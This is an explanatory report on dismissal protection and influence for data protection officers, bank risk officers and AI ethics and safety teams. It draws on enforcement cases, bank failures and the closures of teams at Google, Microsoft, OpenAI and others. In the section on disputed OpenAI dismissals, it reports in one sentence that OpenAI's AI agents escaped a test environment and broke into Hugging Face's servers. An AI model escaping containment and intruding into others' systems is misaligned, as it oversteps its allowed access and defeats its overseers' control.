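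In September 2022, Berlin's data protection commissioner announced a fine of €525,000 against a subsidiary of an online retail group. The subsidiary's data protection officer was also managing director of two group companies that processed personal data on its behalf, so the same person ran these companies and had to monitor them. The commissioner had issued a warning in 2021, and the subsidiary kept the arrangement for almost a year afterwards, which counted against it. The fine was not yet final when it was announced.

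In April 2022 the Dutch regulator fined the country's tax authority €3.7 million over a secret list of people suspected of fraud. The fine included €450,000 for waiting more than a year to ask the DPO for advice on the list's risks. This case relates most closely to the purpose of the DPO role, because early advice might have prevented some of the harm.

Most enforcement has concerned simpler failings. The EDPB lists 11 Italian decisions against public bodies in 2021 and 2022, over matters such as missing DPOs, unpublished contact details and conflicts of interest. In May 2022, France's regulator, CNIL, ordered 22 municipalities to appoint a DPO. Croatia's regulator opened 417 enforcement actions during the joint campaign. CNIL's *The role and resources of the data protection officer* (2024) reports that the regulator's overall assessment from its 2023 inspections was positive, although it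 found infringements and unequal resources.

The EDPB's list includes few cases about retaliation. Retaliation may be rare, but it is also much harder to prove than a conflict of interest. A regulator can see from an organisation chart that the DPO heads another department, but has to infer why a manager denied the DPO a promotion. In some countries, regulators also can't fine public authorities, whose DPOs are the most likely to lack resources.

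### Strong officers with and without a mandate

Before the GDPR, only some European countries required companies to have a privacy officer, so researchers could compare countries with and without a mandate. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, did so in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). They interviewed privacy officers, regulators and others in Germany, France, Spain, Britain and the United States, focusing on large companies and on officers well regarded by their peers.

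Bamberger and Mulligan found the most influential privacy officers in Germany and the United States, even though the two countries had different legal requirements. Germany had required many companies to appoint a DPO since the 1970s. The United States had no general requirement, although health-care providers and insurers had to designate a privacy official. The influential officers had access to senior management, took part in decisions about new products and worked through colleagues in the business units. In the other three countries studied, privacy officers tended to have less influence on strategy and focus more on legal compliance.

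In the United States, Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the officers' influence largely to uncertainty about what the law required. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against any "unfair or deceptive" practice, and it gradually extended this power to new uses of data. State laws required companies to tell customers when their data had leaked, which made failures public. Managers had no fixed list of tasks that would satisfy the FTC, so they needed someone who could predict what regulators and customers would object to. The officers also shared methods through a growing professional association.

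German DPOs had legal independence, and they also had allies in the works councils, which negotiated over the monitoring of employees. Scandals about companies spying on their staff had made privacy a public concern. German law also left companies largely to decide for themselves how to apply broad principles. In France and Spain, by contrast, companies had to register their databases with the regulator, and this paperwork took up much of the officers' attention.

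The American case shows that a company may give a privacy officer power even when the law doesn't require it to appoint one. But this is a weak argument for leaving the matter to companies, because American officers owed much of their influence to the threat of enforcement, which gave chief executives more reason to listen to them.

The FTC has also imposed protected posts on particular companies. Its 2019 settlement with Facebook required the company to designate compliance officers for its privacy programme, whom only an independent board committee could remove. Facebook already had privacy staff, but the FTC evidently thought voluntary arrangements were not enough after the company had broken an earlier settlement.

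The German case is harder to interpret because either the mandate or the works councils and public concern may have made German DPOs strong. The GDPR later extended the mandate to France and Spain, which allows a partial test. The French surveys show that many DPOs have little time and no budget, which suggests that the mandate was not the main source of German officers' strength. However, those surveys include thousands of small organisations, while Bamberger and Mulligan studied leading officers at large companies. The fairest comparison is with the 16% of French DPOs who are specialists, most of whom do have a budget and a part in important projects.

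### Symbolic compliance

The legal scholar Ari Waldman objects that the leaders of a privacy department are the wrong people to ask whether it works. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Waldman interviewed the engineers, designers and lawyers who create technology products. Many had little exposure to the privacy officer's ambitious goals. Engineers often took privacy to mean only giving users notice or encrypting their data, and some dealt with it only in a brief conversation with a lawyer shortly before the product was finished.

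Waldman's book *Industry Unbound* (2021) extends this fieldwork to privacy professionals. It describes how companies turn privacy law into checklists, forms and software that produce a record of compliance while they collect as much data as before. Most of the privacy staff are sincere, but they accept narrow definitions of their job because their employers reward them for helping products to launch, and over time those definitions come to seem natural.

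Waldman builds on the work of the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied how American employers responded to civil rights law. In Edelman's theory, employers respond to a vague legal duty, such as the duty not to discriminate, by creating policies, complaint procedures and compliance offices that make them look lawful. The professionals who run these offices then reinterpret the law in terms of management goals, such as avoiding lawsuits. Eventually, employers help to determine what the law means, because judges begin to treat the existence of an office or procedure as evidence that the employer obeys the law, even if discrimination continues.

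Bamberger and Mulligan think that open-ended law gives a skilled officer influence, but in Edelman's account it lets the company decide that it already complies. Both can be right about different companies. Much depends on whether an outsider who knows the business checks the results or only checks that the company has an officer and a procedure.

Waldman's evidence is also limited, because it comes mainly from technology companies, many of them American and without a legally protected DPO, and from people who were willing to talk. Engineers may not know about projects that a privacy officer stopped before the design work began. The regulators' survey gives some evidence that DPOs have influence, since only a small minority said that their organisation followed their advice poorly.

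A symbolic office can also acquire real influence, as Edelman acknowledged. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly studied this in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), which followed workplace equality at 708 American workplaces between 1971 and 2002. Employers that made a particular person or committee responsible for diversity saw broader increases in the share of women and Black people in management than those that relied on training or mentoring. These employers may have been more committed to diversity from the start, though following the same workplaces over time partly accounts for that. The study doesn't concern privacy, but it is a reason not to assume that compliance posts are merely symbolic.

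### Whether DPOs reduce violations

There appears to be no published study that isolates the effect of having a DPO on data breaches or violations of privacy law. The closest attempts rely on DPOs' opinions.

CNIL's *What are the economic benefits of having a DPO for a company?* (2025) is based on a January 2024 survey of 3,625 DPOs and interviews with ten more, whom a DPO association had proposed. In the survey, 42% of DPOs thought that their role helped their company win contracts. DPOs in large companies, and in companies that treated compliance as an opportunity, were more likely to say that they could prevent fines and breaches. One interviewed DPO reported that the share of staff who clicked on suspicious links fell from 21% to 5% after training on fraudulent emails.

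CNIL concludes that a DPO can be a profitable investment. But the DPOs were judging their own usefulness, and the study didn't compare their companies with similar ones without a DPO. The companies that gave DPOs more resources were also the most committed to compliance, so, as with cautious banks, the commitment itself may have produced the benefits.

*DPO survey* (2024), by the Austrian campaign group noyb, covered more than 1,000 privacy professionals, 74% of whom said a regulator visiting an average company would find "relevant violations". This does not prove that DPOs are useless, because there might have been more violations without them, and the respondents were judging companies in general rather than the effect of the post.

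A simple comparison of companies with and without a DPO would mislead, because the GDPR requires the post where data processing is most extensive or sensitive. A hospital, for example, has a DPO but also has more to lose in a cyberattack than a bakery does. Reported breaches are also a poor measure of a DPO's effect. A DPO who recognises a breach and insists on telling the regulator makes the organisation's record look worse, while a company without a DPO may never notice the breach. Fines are a poor measure because they depend on which organisations the regulator chooses to investigate.

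The GDPR also took effect everywhere in the EU on the same day, so there were no member states without it to use as a comparison. Researchers could instead have used Germany's decision to raise its threshold for requiring a DPO from ten people to 20, and compared companies that no longer needed one with slightly larger companies that still did. They would have needed to know how many people in each company constantly worked with personal data, which ordinary business statistics don't show. Researchers could do a better study if Germany repeals its national duty in 2028, but they would have to record beforehand which companies have a DPO only because German law requires it, and how well those companies comply.

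## What bank failures and interviews show about overruled risk officers

Investigators of a collapsed financial company can question its managers under oath and read their emails, so they can trace step by step what happened to a risk officer's objection. Three notable cases are HBOS, a British bank that needed a rescue in 2008; MF Global, an American broker that went bankrupt in 2011; and Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023.

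The law did not require any of these companies to get its board's consent before removing the risk officer. The cases show what can happen to an officer without dismissal protection, but they are only indirect evidence of what protection would have changed.

### Paul Moore's dismissal from HBOS

In 2004, HBOS chief executive James Crosby dismissed Paul Moore, the bank's head of group regulatory risk. Britain had no rule at the time on who could remove a bank's head of risk, and the Walker Review recommended one only in 2009. Moore could rely only on whistleblower protection. He brought a claim, which HBOS settled on terms that barred him from discussing the matter in public.

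In February 2009 Moore broke that silence in written evidence to the Treasury Committee of the House of Commons. He said he had warned the board that HBOS was growing too fast and that its controls had not kept up with its sales culture. Crosby had then given Moore's job to a sales manager with no background in risk. By the time Moore gave evidence, Crosby was deputy chairman of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), Britain's financial regulator. He denied the allegations but resigned from the FSA within days.

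HBOS replied that KPMG had already investigated Moore's complaint and found no merit in it. According to Compliance Monitor's *Right man for the job*, KPMG concluded that HBOS had not removed Moore for being "excessively robust in the discharge of his functions". KPMG was also the bank's auditor, so it was judging a paying client. But Moore had once been a partner at KPMG, and Tax Research UK's *The time has come to investigate KPMG for audit failure at HBOS* (2015) calls it paradoxical that the firm endorsed the dismissal. Neither connection establishes why Crosby removed Moore.

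The evidence that the risk function was weak is better than the evidence about Crosby's motive. Compliance Monitor points out that the FSA had known of problems with risk management at HBOS since the end of 2002, and that a review by another accounting firm, PricewaterhouseCoopers, confirmed them. In December 2004, soon after Moore's dismissal, the FSA agreed with him on this point, finding that the group's risk staff still lacked the necessary influence over the business.

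The FSA's successors, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the PRA, published their inquiry, *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), seven years after the rescue. They held the board and senior management ultimately responsible. According to a summary in Comsure's *UK regulators report on the failure of HBOS Group*, executives had pursued rapid growth without any challenge from the board or from control functions, which include risk and compliance. The FCA and PRA also criticised the FSA for trusting banks' senior managers and control functions too much and testing them too little.

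Moore (2015), in *HBOS collapse*, claimed vindication and wanted the authorities to pursue more of the bank's former directors and managers. The inquiry supports Moore's general warning about growth and weak challenge. But Moore's job was to check compliance with financial regulation, including how staff sold products to customers. The largest losses came from loans to companies, many of them in commercial property. HBOS also had almost four years to change course after Moore's dismissal. It is far from certain that keeping Moore would have saved the bank.

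### Michael Roseman's objections at MF Global

MF Global brokered futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. The rules that require large banks to have a CRO did not apply to it. It created the post after an employee in Memphis lost $141 million in February 2008 by betting on wheat without permission. Two consulting firms recommended a CRO, and Michael Roseman took the job that August.

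In March 2010 Jon Corzine, a former chairman of Goldman Sachs and governor of New Jersey, became chairman and chief executive of MF Global, which was losing money. To raise profits quickly, he had the company buy bonds issued by financially weak European governments, including Italy, Spain, Portugal and Ireland. MF Global borrowed most of the money by pledging the bonds to its lenders until they matured, and accounting rules let it record the profit at once.

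This exposed MF Global to two risks. A government might default on its bonds, or the lenders might demand more cash as security if the price of the bonds or MF Global's credit rating fell. The company could therefore run out of cash even if every government repaid its debts in full.

Roseman (2012), in *Statement of Michael K. Roseman*, told Congress that he and Corzine disagreed in the summer of 2010 about the danger of a default but settled on a limit of $1 billion, with no bond to run for more than 12 months. By mid-September the positions had grown to between $1.5 billion and $2 billion, and Roseman told Corzine that any further increase needed the board's approval. The board approved $4 billion. In the same month, according to the House Financial Services Committee's *Staff Report* (2012), Corzine hired a search firm to find a new CRO.

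The table follows the limit from then on.

| Date | Limit on the bonds | Position of the CRO |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2010 | $1 billion | Roseman agreed, with reservations |
| September 2010 | $4 billion | Roseman took the matter to the board and voiced concern |
| November 2010 | $4.75 billion | Roseman warned that lenders might all demand cash at once |
| March 2011 | $5.8 billion | Michael Stockman, the new CRO, supported the increase |
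| June 2011 | $8.5 billion | Stockman supported it if the company had enough cash for a crisis |
| August 2011 | No new purchases | Stockman had advised reducing the risk |

At the November meeting some directors called Roseman's scenarios implausible. The board approved the increase but asked to review the limits early in 2011. Also in November, Corzine told Roseman to stop reporting directly to the board and report instead to the chief operating officer, Bradley Abelow, who had been Corzine's chief of staff when Corzine was governor. Corzine dismissed Roseman in January 2011.

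The committee's staff concluded that the new reporting line "effectively sidelined" the CRO and deprived the board of an independent view. The staff worked for the Republican majority, and Corzine was a prominent Democrat, but House Financial Services Committee Democrats accepted a number of the staff's observations in *Ranking Member Capuano Releases Addendum to Majority Staff Report on MF Global* (2012).

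MF Global had an innocent explanation for replacing Roseman. Stockman (2012), in *Statement of Michael G. Stockman*, recalled hearing in his job interviews that the company wanted a CRO who could help turn it into an investment bank. The explanation was plausible because Stockman had spent more than a decade as a risk officer at the Swiss bank UBS. Under a rule like the GDPR's, Roseman's case would have depended on whether this was the real reason for replacing him.

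Stockman did not clearly have less authority than Roseman. The weaker reporting line began in Roseman's last months in the job. Stockman described the duties as "largely the same" and told a House Financial Services Committee hearing (*The Collapse of MF Global, Part 2*, 2012) that the CRO still reported to the board on risk from time to time. The finance department was responsible for managing the company's supply of cash.

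The company lost some of what Roseman knew when it replaced him with Stockman. The two met for about an hour, and Stockman could not recall Roseman raising specific concerns about the bonds. Stockman also read the minutes of the board's recent meetings and took some confidence from seeing that the directors had discussed the risks, so Roseman's unsuccessful warning helped to reassure his successor.

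By July 2011 Stockman was worried too, and advised Corzine to buy hedges, investments that would rise in value if the bonds fell. In August Stockman told the board that MF Global might need up to $930 million in extra cash. Corzine and the directors thought hedging too expensive. They decided to stop adding to the bonds and let the existing ones mature.

Stockman later called this an informed business judgment. The bankruptcy trustee, Louis Freeh, was harsher, finding that management had ignored Stockman's advice, according to Financial Advisor's *Corzine blamed for putting MF Global on path to disaster*. The board seems to have followed only the less expensive half of the advice. By then the company's net position was about four and a half times its equity, the owners' money available to absorb losses.

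In October 2011 rating agencies downgraded MF Global, lenders demanded cash and customers left. The firm filed for bankruptcy on 31 October with $1.6 billion missing from customer accounts. Roseman had been right about the lenders but not yet about the governments, since none of their bonds was known to have defaulted when Stockman testified three months later.

A rule requiring the board's consent to remove a CRO might not have saved Roseman's job. The directors had heard the warning in person and still sided with Corzine. In June 2011, when they asked to meet without management, Corzine remarked outside the meeting that they might want to find another chief executive, which made it harder to oppose him. Yet at least one director, Martin Glynn, had told Stockman in February that the size of the bond positions was a concern. A vote on Roseman's removal would have given Glynn a chance to ask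 why Corzine wanted a new CRO just before the board was due to review the limits.

### The vacancy at Silicon Valley Bank

Laura Izurieta stepped down as CRO of Silicon Valley Bank's parent company in April 2022 and left in October, according to a company filing cited by Fortune (2023). The next CRO, Kim Olson, started in December, according to Bloomberg Law's *SVB’s Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus for Fed, Lawyers* (2023), and SVB (2023) announced the appointment on 4 January. The company therefore had no CRO for about eight months, although a federal rule required one. Fortune could not establish who managed its risks during that time.

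On 31 May 2022, soon after the CRO's post fell vacant, the bank's supervisors wrote to its directors that they had found the risk management programme ineffective and the board's oversight inadequate (Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation, 2022). They ordered the board to plan private meetings with the heads of risk and internal audit, but did not mention that the CRO had stepped down.

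The supervisors' criticisms show that the post was weak even when someone filled it. The board's risk committee had not met the CRO without other executives present. It relied heavily on the chief executive to judge the CRO's performance, so an officer who annoyed the chief executive could expect a poor review. Committees run by the business units made many risk decisions, and risk staff had no clear way to challenge them. In the supervisors' words, the risk function "either lacks or has not effectively used its authority and stature".

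Supervisors had already noted in April 2020 that the risk function lacked authority, tools and resources, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, but they still rated the bank's management satisfactory. The legal requirement to have a CRO did little to strengthen the post while the supervisors who enforced that requirement tolerated the post's weakness.

The bank failed because it had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose, and because its depositors withdrew their money when they learned of the losses. The Federal Reserve's April review (2023) listed four main causes, and the vacancy was not among them. The first was that the board and management failed to manage their risks, and the other three concerned the Federal Reserve's own supervision and rules.

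Other failings seem more important. American Banker's *Fed's Barr* lists several from the review. The bank had failed its own tests of whether it could withstand a loss of funding, had removed hedges against rising interest rates, and had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. It had also bought most of the bonds before Izurieta stepped down. A new CRO could not have undone those purchases cheaply, but might have fought to keep the hedges or to raise capital earlier.

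Long vacancies also occur elsewhere. Clifford Rossi, a former CRO of Citigroup's consumer lending business, told ThinkAdvisor (*SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months*, 2023) that the post had been empty for eight months before Rossi arrived in 2007. Rossi still thought such a gap made it hard to manage risk properly across a whole bank. The vacancy at Silicon Valley Bank was probably a sign of how little its leaders valued the risk function, and at most a minor cause of the bank's failure.

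This case also differs from the other two because the supervisors' letter does not describe a CRO whose warnings were rejected. Dismissal protection would not have helped much if nobody objected. A deadline for filling the post and regular private meetings with the directors would have addressed the problems the supervisors found more directly.

### How some CROs gained influence

Anette Mikes of Harvard Business School studied chief risk officers before anyone knew which banks would fail. For *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, she surveyed senior risk officers at 15 large international banks between June 2006 and June 2007 and conducted more than fifty interviews.

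Mikes rated each CRO's involvement in strategy by asking about four activities: advising on new ventures, taking part in the board's strategic decisions, watching for major changes in the bank's environment, and checking planned acquisitions for risk. Eight of the 15 CROs stood out for their involvement, and they formed two groups of four that had gained their influence in quite different ways.

Mikes calls one group of CROs strategic advisors. They had long experience of banking, remembered earlier losses and crises, and often visited the business units to learn what was going on. They used statistical models as a guide to trends but trusted their own judgment more. Colleagues listened to them because they knew what could go wrong, and they used that knowledge to question the assumptions behind business plans.

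The other CROs, the strategic controllers, had their staff model each business unit's risk-adjusted returns, and persuaded top management to use the results in planning and in judging performance. This gave the CROs a say in where the bank invested, without a formal veto.

Good models were not enough to achieve this. At one bank, the risk staff had finished developing the necessary methods, but the CRO had little part in strategy. The measurements threatened managers whose units looked worse under them, so the CRO needed political skill and support from the top. At the other six banks, the risk function was busy complying with new international capital rules.

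The reporting line mattered somewhat. Two-thirds of the influential CROs reported directly to the chief executive, which Mikes reads as partly a sign of the support they already had. Many also delegated routine measurement and reporting to a senior deputy, which left them time for the board's larger decisions. A law can require a reporting line, and perhaps enough staff to allow such delegation, but it can't supply the experience or political skill that colleagues respected.

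Mikes also describes a conflict between advising the business and policing it. A CRO who relies too heavily on regulation loses credibility as an adviser, while one who gets too close to the business may stop policing it. Protection from dismissal helps mainly with the second problem and doesn't improve the officer's advice.

The study is limited evidence that CROs' influence reduces risk. The CROs reported their own involvement, and Mikes recruited them with help from a panel of risk officers at the British Bankers' Association, so the most active CROs may have been the most likely to take part. Mikes thought it too early to compare the banks' results in the financial crisis. Involvement in strategy can also mean helping a bank expand. In the study's clearest example, a CRO played a pivotal role in a decision to enter the Chinese market and then helped carry it out.

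### Why successful objections leave fewer traces

The three inquiries describe a few cases where a risk officer changed a decision, all at MF Global. Roseman obtained the first limit of $1 billion and the 12-month maximum, and later made Corzine take the question to the board. After Stockman's warning in August 2011, the board stopped new purchases. Neither officer had legal protection, and their successes were too small to save the company. If it had survived, outsiders would probably never have heard of these successes.

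Investigators study failures, so they mostly find warnings that managers ignored, which is a form of selection bias. Suppose the risk officers of 100 banks each object to a dangerous plan. Ninety banks drop the plan and survive. The other ten go ahead, and five survive by luck while five fail. An inquiry into each failure would find an overruled officer, and a reader might conclude that banks ignore their risk officers, even though 90 of the 100 banks listened.

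Failure inquiries would also leave out the five lucky banks, which overruled their risk officers and avoided disaster. Overruling a risk officer would then seem always to end in disaster, when in the example it did so only half the time. Such inquiries can therefore make risk officers look both less influential and more accurate than they are.

Confidentiality adds to the problem. Supervisors marked their 2022 letter to Silicon Valley Bank strictly confidential, and the Federal Reserve released it only after the bank failed. The congressional staff who investigated MF Global examined more than 243,000 documents and conducted over fifty interviews. Nobody makes a comparable effort to find out why a healthy bank turned down a loan, and the bank has commercial reasons not to explain. If managers never propose a plan because they expect the CRO to object, there are no documents to examine.

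Hindsight affects how investigators judge the warnings they do find. The Federal Reserve acknowledged this in its review of Silicon Valley Bank, which it also completed under time pressure. A risk officer who objects to everything will have objected to whatever eventually goes wrong. If lenders had stayed calm in October 2011, Roseman's scenarios might now look too cautious, as some directors thought they were.

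These cases can still show how an officer loses influence. At MF Global, the search for a replacement and the change of reporting line both came before the dismissal, so a rule that applies only at dismissal would have taken effect late. The cases can't show how often this happens, or how often an officer with better protection prevails. To estimate those frequencies, researchers would need confidential files from both failed and surviving banks. They could select risky proposals by date, before looking at the outcomes, and record whether the CRO objected to each one, what the bank then did and what protection the CRO had. Bank supervisors already hold many of these files.

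## What happened to voluntary AI ethics and safety teams

From about 2017, large technology companies hired researchers, engineers and social scientists to find out what harm their AI systems might do. Companies have since closed several of these voluntary teams. The record of closures comes mostly from journalists, company statements and people who had just left or lost their jobs, and it covers a few famous companies far better than the rest of the industry.

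### Eight teams, 2020 to 2026

| Team | Founded | What happened | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Ethical AI | 2017 | Both leaders lost their jobs, in December 2020 and February 2021; the team continued | One had resigned and the other had broken security rules |
| Twitter, machine-learning ethics | By early 2021 | The company laid off all but one member in November 2022 | Heavy losses across the company |
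| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | By 2020 | About 30 people in 2020, seven after October 2022, closed in March 2023 | The work would move to product teams |
| Meta, Responsible AI | 2019 | Split up in November 2023, with most staff moving to generative AI products | The work would continue across the company |
| OpenAI, Superalignment | July 2023 | Dissolved in May 2024 | The work would continue across its research groups |
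| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | By 2024 | Dissolved in October 2024, when its leader resigned | Members moved to other teams |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | Autumn 2024 | Disbanded in February 2026 | Members moved to other roles |
| OpenAI, Preparedness | October 2023 | Work divided by subject in July 2026 | OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team |

Google never closed its AI ethics team, which Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led together until late 2020. Managers then told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take the Google employees' names off it. Gebru set conditions for staying, and Google replied that it accepted her resignation, though she says it fired her. Mitchell then searched her own work emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru, and Google dismissed her for moving confidential files out of the company. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*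 (Frimpong, 2026) counts both departures as dismissals.

In 2021 Twitter's AI ethics team published evidence that the company's photo-cropping tool slightly favoured white people over Black people and women over men, and Twitter largely stopped using the tool in response. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and laid off about half the staff a week later, saying the company was losing more than $4 million a day.

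Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped designers and engineers apply the company's AI principles to particular products. In October 2022 a vice president told the team that its work would move into the product groups. In a leaked recording of the meeting, he also said that top executives wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. Microsoft closed what remained of the team during a round of 10,000 layoffs.

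OpenAI has reorganised its safety work most often. Its Superalignment team was meant to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the company's computing power (TNW). The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI closed the team, moved its remaining members into its wider research and announced a new safety committee less than ten days later. By August at least eight more safety researchers had left, including the co-founder John Schulman (Fortune).

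The AGI Readiness team studied how well prepared OpenAI and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. It ended when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The Mission Alignment team lasted 16 months. OpenAI confirmed that it had given the team's members other roles (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and has since left.

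OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, but OpenAI denied this to TNW (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). Both agree that separate senior staff now handle biological and cyber risks. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team for about five months, moved to studying AI systems that improve themselves.

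### Moving the work closer to the products

Apart from Twitter, the companies that broke up a team usually said the work would continue elsewhere, often closer to the products. This can be a good reason because, as TNW points out, the people who build a model know it better than a central team does, and a central team can end up filing warnings that are then forgotten. OpenAI also slowed the release of its next model in August 2026, after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached a threshold the company calls critical. This shows that someone at OpenAI could still restrain a release after the reorganisation, although the company has not said who made the decision.

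In the three-lines model, moving safety specialists into product teams takes them out of the second line, where they challenge the business, and puts them in the first, where their manager's success may depend on launching on time. They learn more about the product but have less freedom to object to it. OpenAI says its risk leaders all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain, which preserves some separation. In July 2026, however, it merged safety into research, with the stated aim of giving safety a more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety, left.

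Outsiders also find ethics and safety work harder to follow when it is divided among several managers rather than done by a named team, because they may not know whom to ask about its conclusions.

### Disputed dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in early January 2026 after a leave of absence, according to The Currency. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* reports that she had criticised a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI told her she was dismissed for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, and said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. Beiermeister calls the allegation "absolutely false".

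Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, treat the case as part of a pattern of silencing. They stress that OpenAI dismissed her within weeks of her objections, which also concerned child safety. They concede that almost nobody could prove retaliation, and argue that this in itself discourages other employees from speaking. The timing is suspicious but also consistent with OpenAI's account, and the public evidence doesn't establish whether the dismissal was retaliation.

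American employers can generally dismiss staff without giving a reason, so OpenAI did not have to prove its account to anyone. The dispute would have been handled differently under the protections used in privacy and banking. Under a just-cause rule like Germany's, OpenAI would have had to establish that the discrimination happened and was serious enough to justify dismissal. Under the GDPR's ban, the question would have been whether Beiermeister's objections were the real reason for her dismissal, and the answer might have depended on who had to prove it. A board consent rule would have let directors examine the evidence before she lost her job. None of these rules would have protected her if the allegation was true. They might not have covered her at all, since a law that protects one designated safety officer need not extend to an executive in charge of product policy.

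A second dispute followed in the autumn, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. The researchers say it punished them for putting safety first. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Korbak says that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material.

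The three also fear that OpenAI will abandon a recent safety commitment, though the company denies that it will, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Google had also cited confidential material when it dismissed Mitchell. Any dismissal protection is hard to apply in such cases, because people who oversee risk have to handle secrets and often have to talk to outsiders. Even in Germany, betraying secrets is typically just cause for removing a DPO. But the GDPR also makes the DPO the regulator's contact person, so an employer can't treat a call to the regulator as a leak. Korbak had no similar legal right to talk to METR. A law that protected safety officers would need to specify whom they may talk to and what they may share, or employers could call ordinary oversight work a breach of confidence.

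### What ethics staff told interviewers

Interviews show better than press reports how much power such teams have while they exist. In late 2019, Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in the United States, for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). All of them worked on "responsible AI", the industry's usual name for efforts to make AI systems fair, transparent and accountable. Eleven volunteered for this work on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked alone.

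Most of the interviewees' employers acted on AI ethics only under outside pressure, usually bad publicity. Volunteers struggled to get credit for this work in performance reviews, and most interviewees said their employer had no way to measure its value. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers, sometimes risking their careers, had investigated possible bias in a model it was about to release.

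Rakova and colleagues also presented their early results at a workshop, where one recommendation was that people at several levels of a company should be able to veto a project. The participants had chosen to attend because they cared about the subject, so the recommendation mainly reflects what supporters of responsible AI wanted. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote the paper, later led the Twitter team that Musk closed.

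Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, all but four of whom focused on AI ethics. Colleagues were usually friendly, but the ethics staff had little authority to demand changes, so they relied on persuasion. The staff described three main obstacles. Managers prioritised launch dates and often consulted them too late to change much. Companies rewarded results they could count, such as revenue or monthly users, while the benefits of an ethical change were hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, broke up the personal relationships the staff depended on.

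Those who objected therefore carried the risk personally. One man, whom the researchers call Dave, had started his company's AI ethics work. He left because he expected to have to blow the whistle on a product one day and saw no protection if he did. Several interviewees thought the danger was greater for people from marginalised groups, and many mentioned Gebru.

The researchers also asked ten product managers at large technology companies about these teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some teams were barely known to the people they were supposed to influence.

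Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals, and many declined, often because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. The study may therefore have missed the people under the tightest restrictions, whose experience could be worse. It may also have attracted people with complaints.

Later research gives a more mixed picture. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, individual enthusiasts improvised most of the responsible AI work. Since 2023, researchers have more often found dedicated jobs, internal rules and regular testing. At some companies, good documentation of a model counts towards an employee's performance targets. But more than 120 of the studies mention companies giving responsible AI less priority than building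 and releasing products, and some describe the jobs as fragile. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), based on interviews with 26 American AI ethics professionals between February and July 2023, notes repeated layoffs and describes contractors and volunteers as important to the work.

So the work could become more professional across the industry while the best-known teams closed. Some of it probably moved into product groups, as the companies said. But people interviewed in 2024 were mostly those whose jobs had survived, which makes the trend look better than it was. Five of the review's nine authors work for Microsoft. Few of the studies deal with generative AI, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the working culture may be different. The interviews therefore provide the least evidence about the companies that a law on safety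 officers would cover.

### Functions that lasted

Frimpong compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using public documents, and concludes that competition weakened ethical oversight at all four. But Frimpong chose these companies partly because they had had public disputes over ethics, so finding tension at each of them is not surprising. Frimpong admits that signs of conflict were less visible at Microsoft, which had formal rules and reviews in place before the rush to release generative AI.

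Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, founded in 2019, survived the layoffs that eliminated the Ethics and Society team. Both groups had the same top executives and faced the same commercial pressure, so comparing them is more informative than most such comparisons. The office is part of the legal department, not a product division. It writes the company's internal rules on AI and oversees reviews of sensitive uses. When Microsoft published a new version of the rules in 2022, it also began to withdraw a feature intended to infer people's emotions from their faces.

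Several advantages could explain why the office survived. Its reviews were part of the procedure for releasing a product, so closing it would have meant replacing the procedure. Its managers did not have to meet launch dates. It also gave Microsoft something to show to business customers and regulators. Deng and colleagues report that customer demand and the prospect of regulation both help staff win support for responsible AI, especially at companies with strong legal departments. IBM and Salesforce, which also sell mainly to other businesses, set up AI ethics functions in the late 2010s and kept them. American privacy officers similarly gained influence through the threat of enforcement, although companies had no general duty to appoint them.

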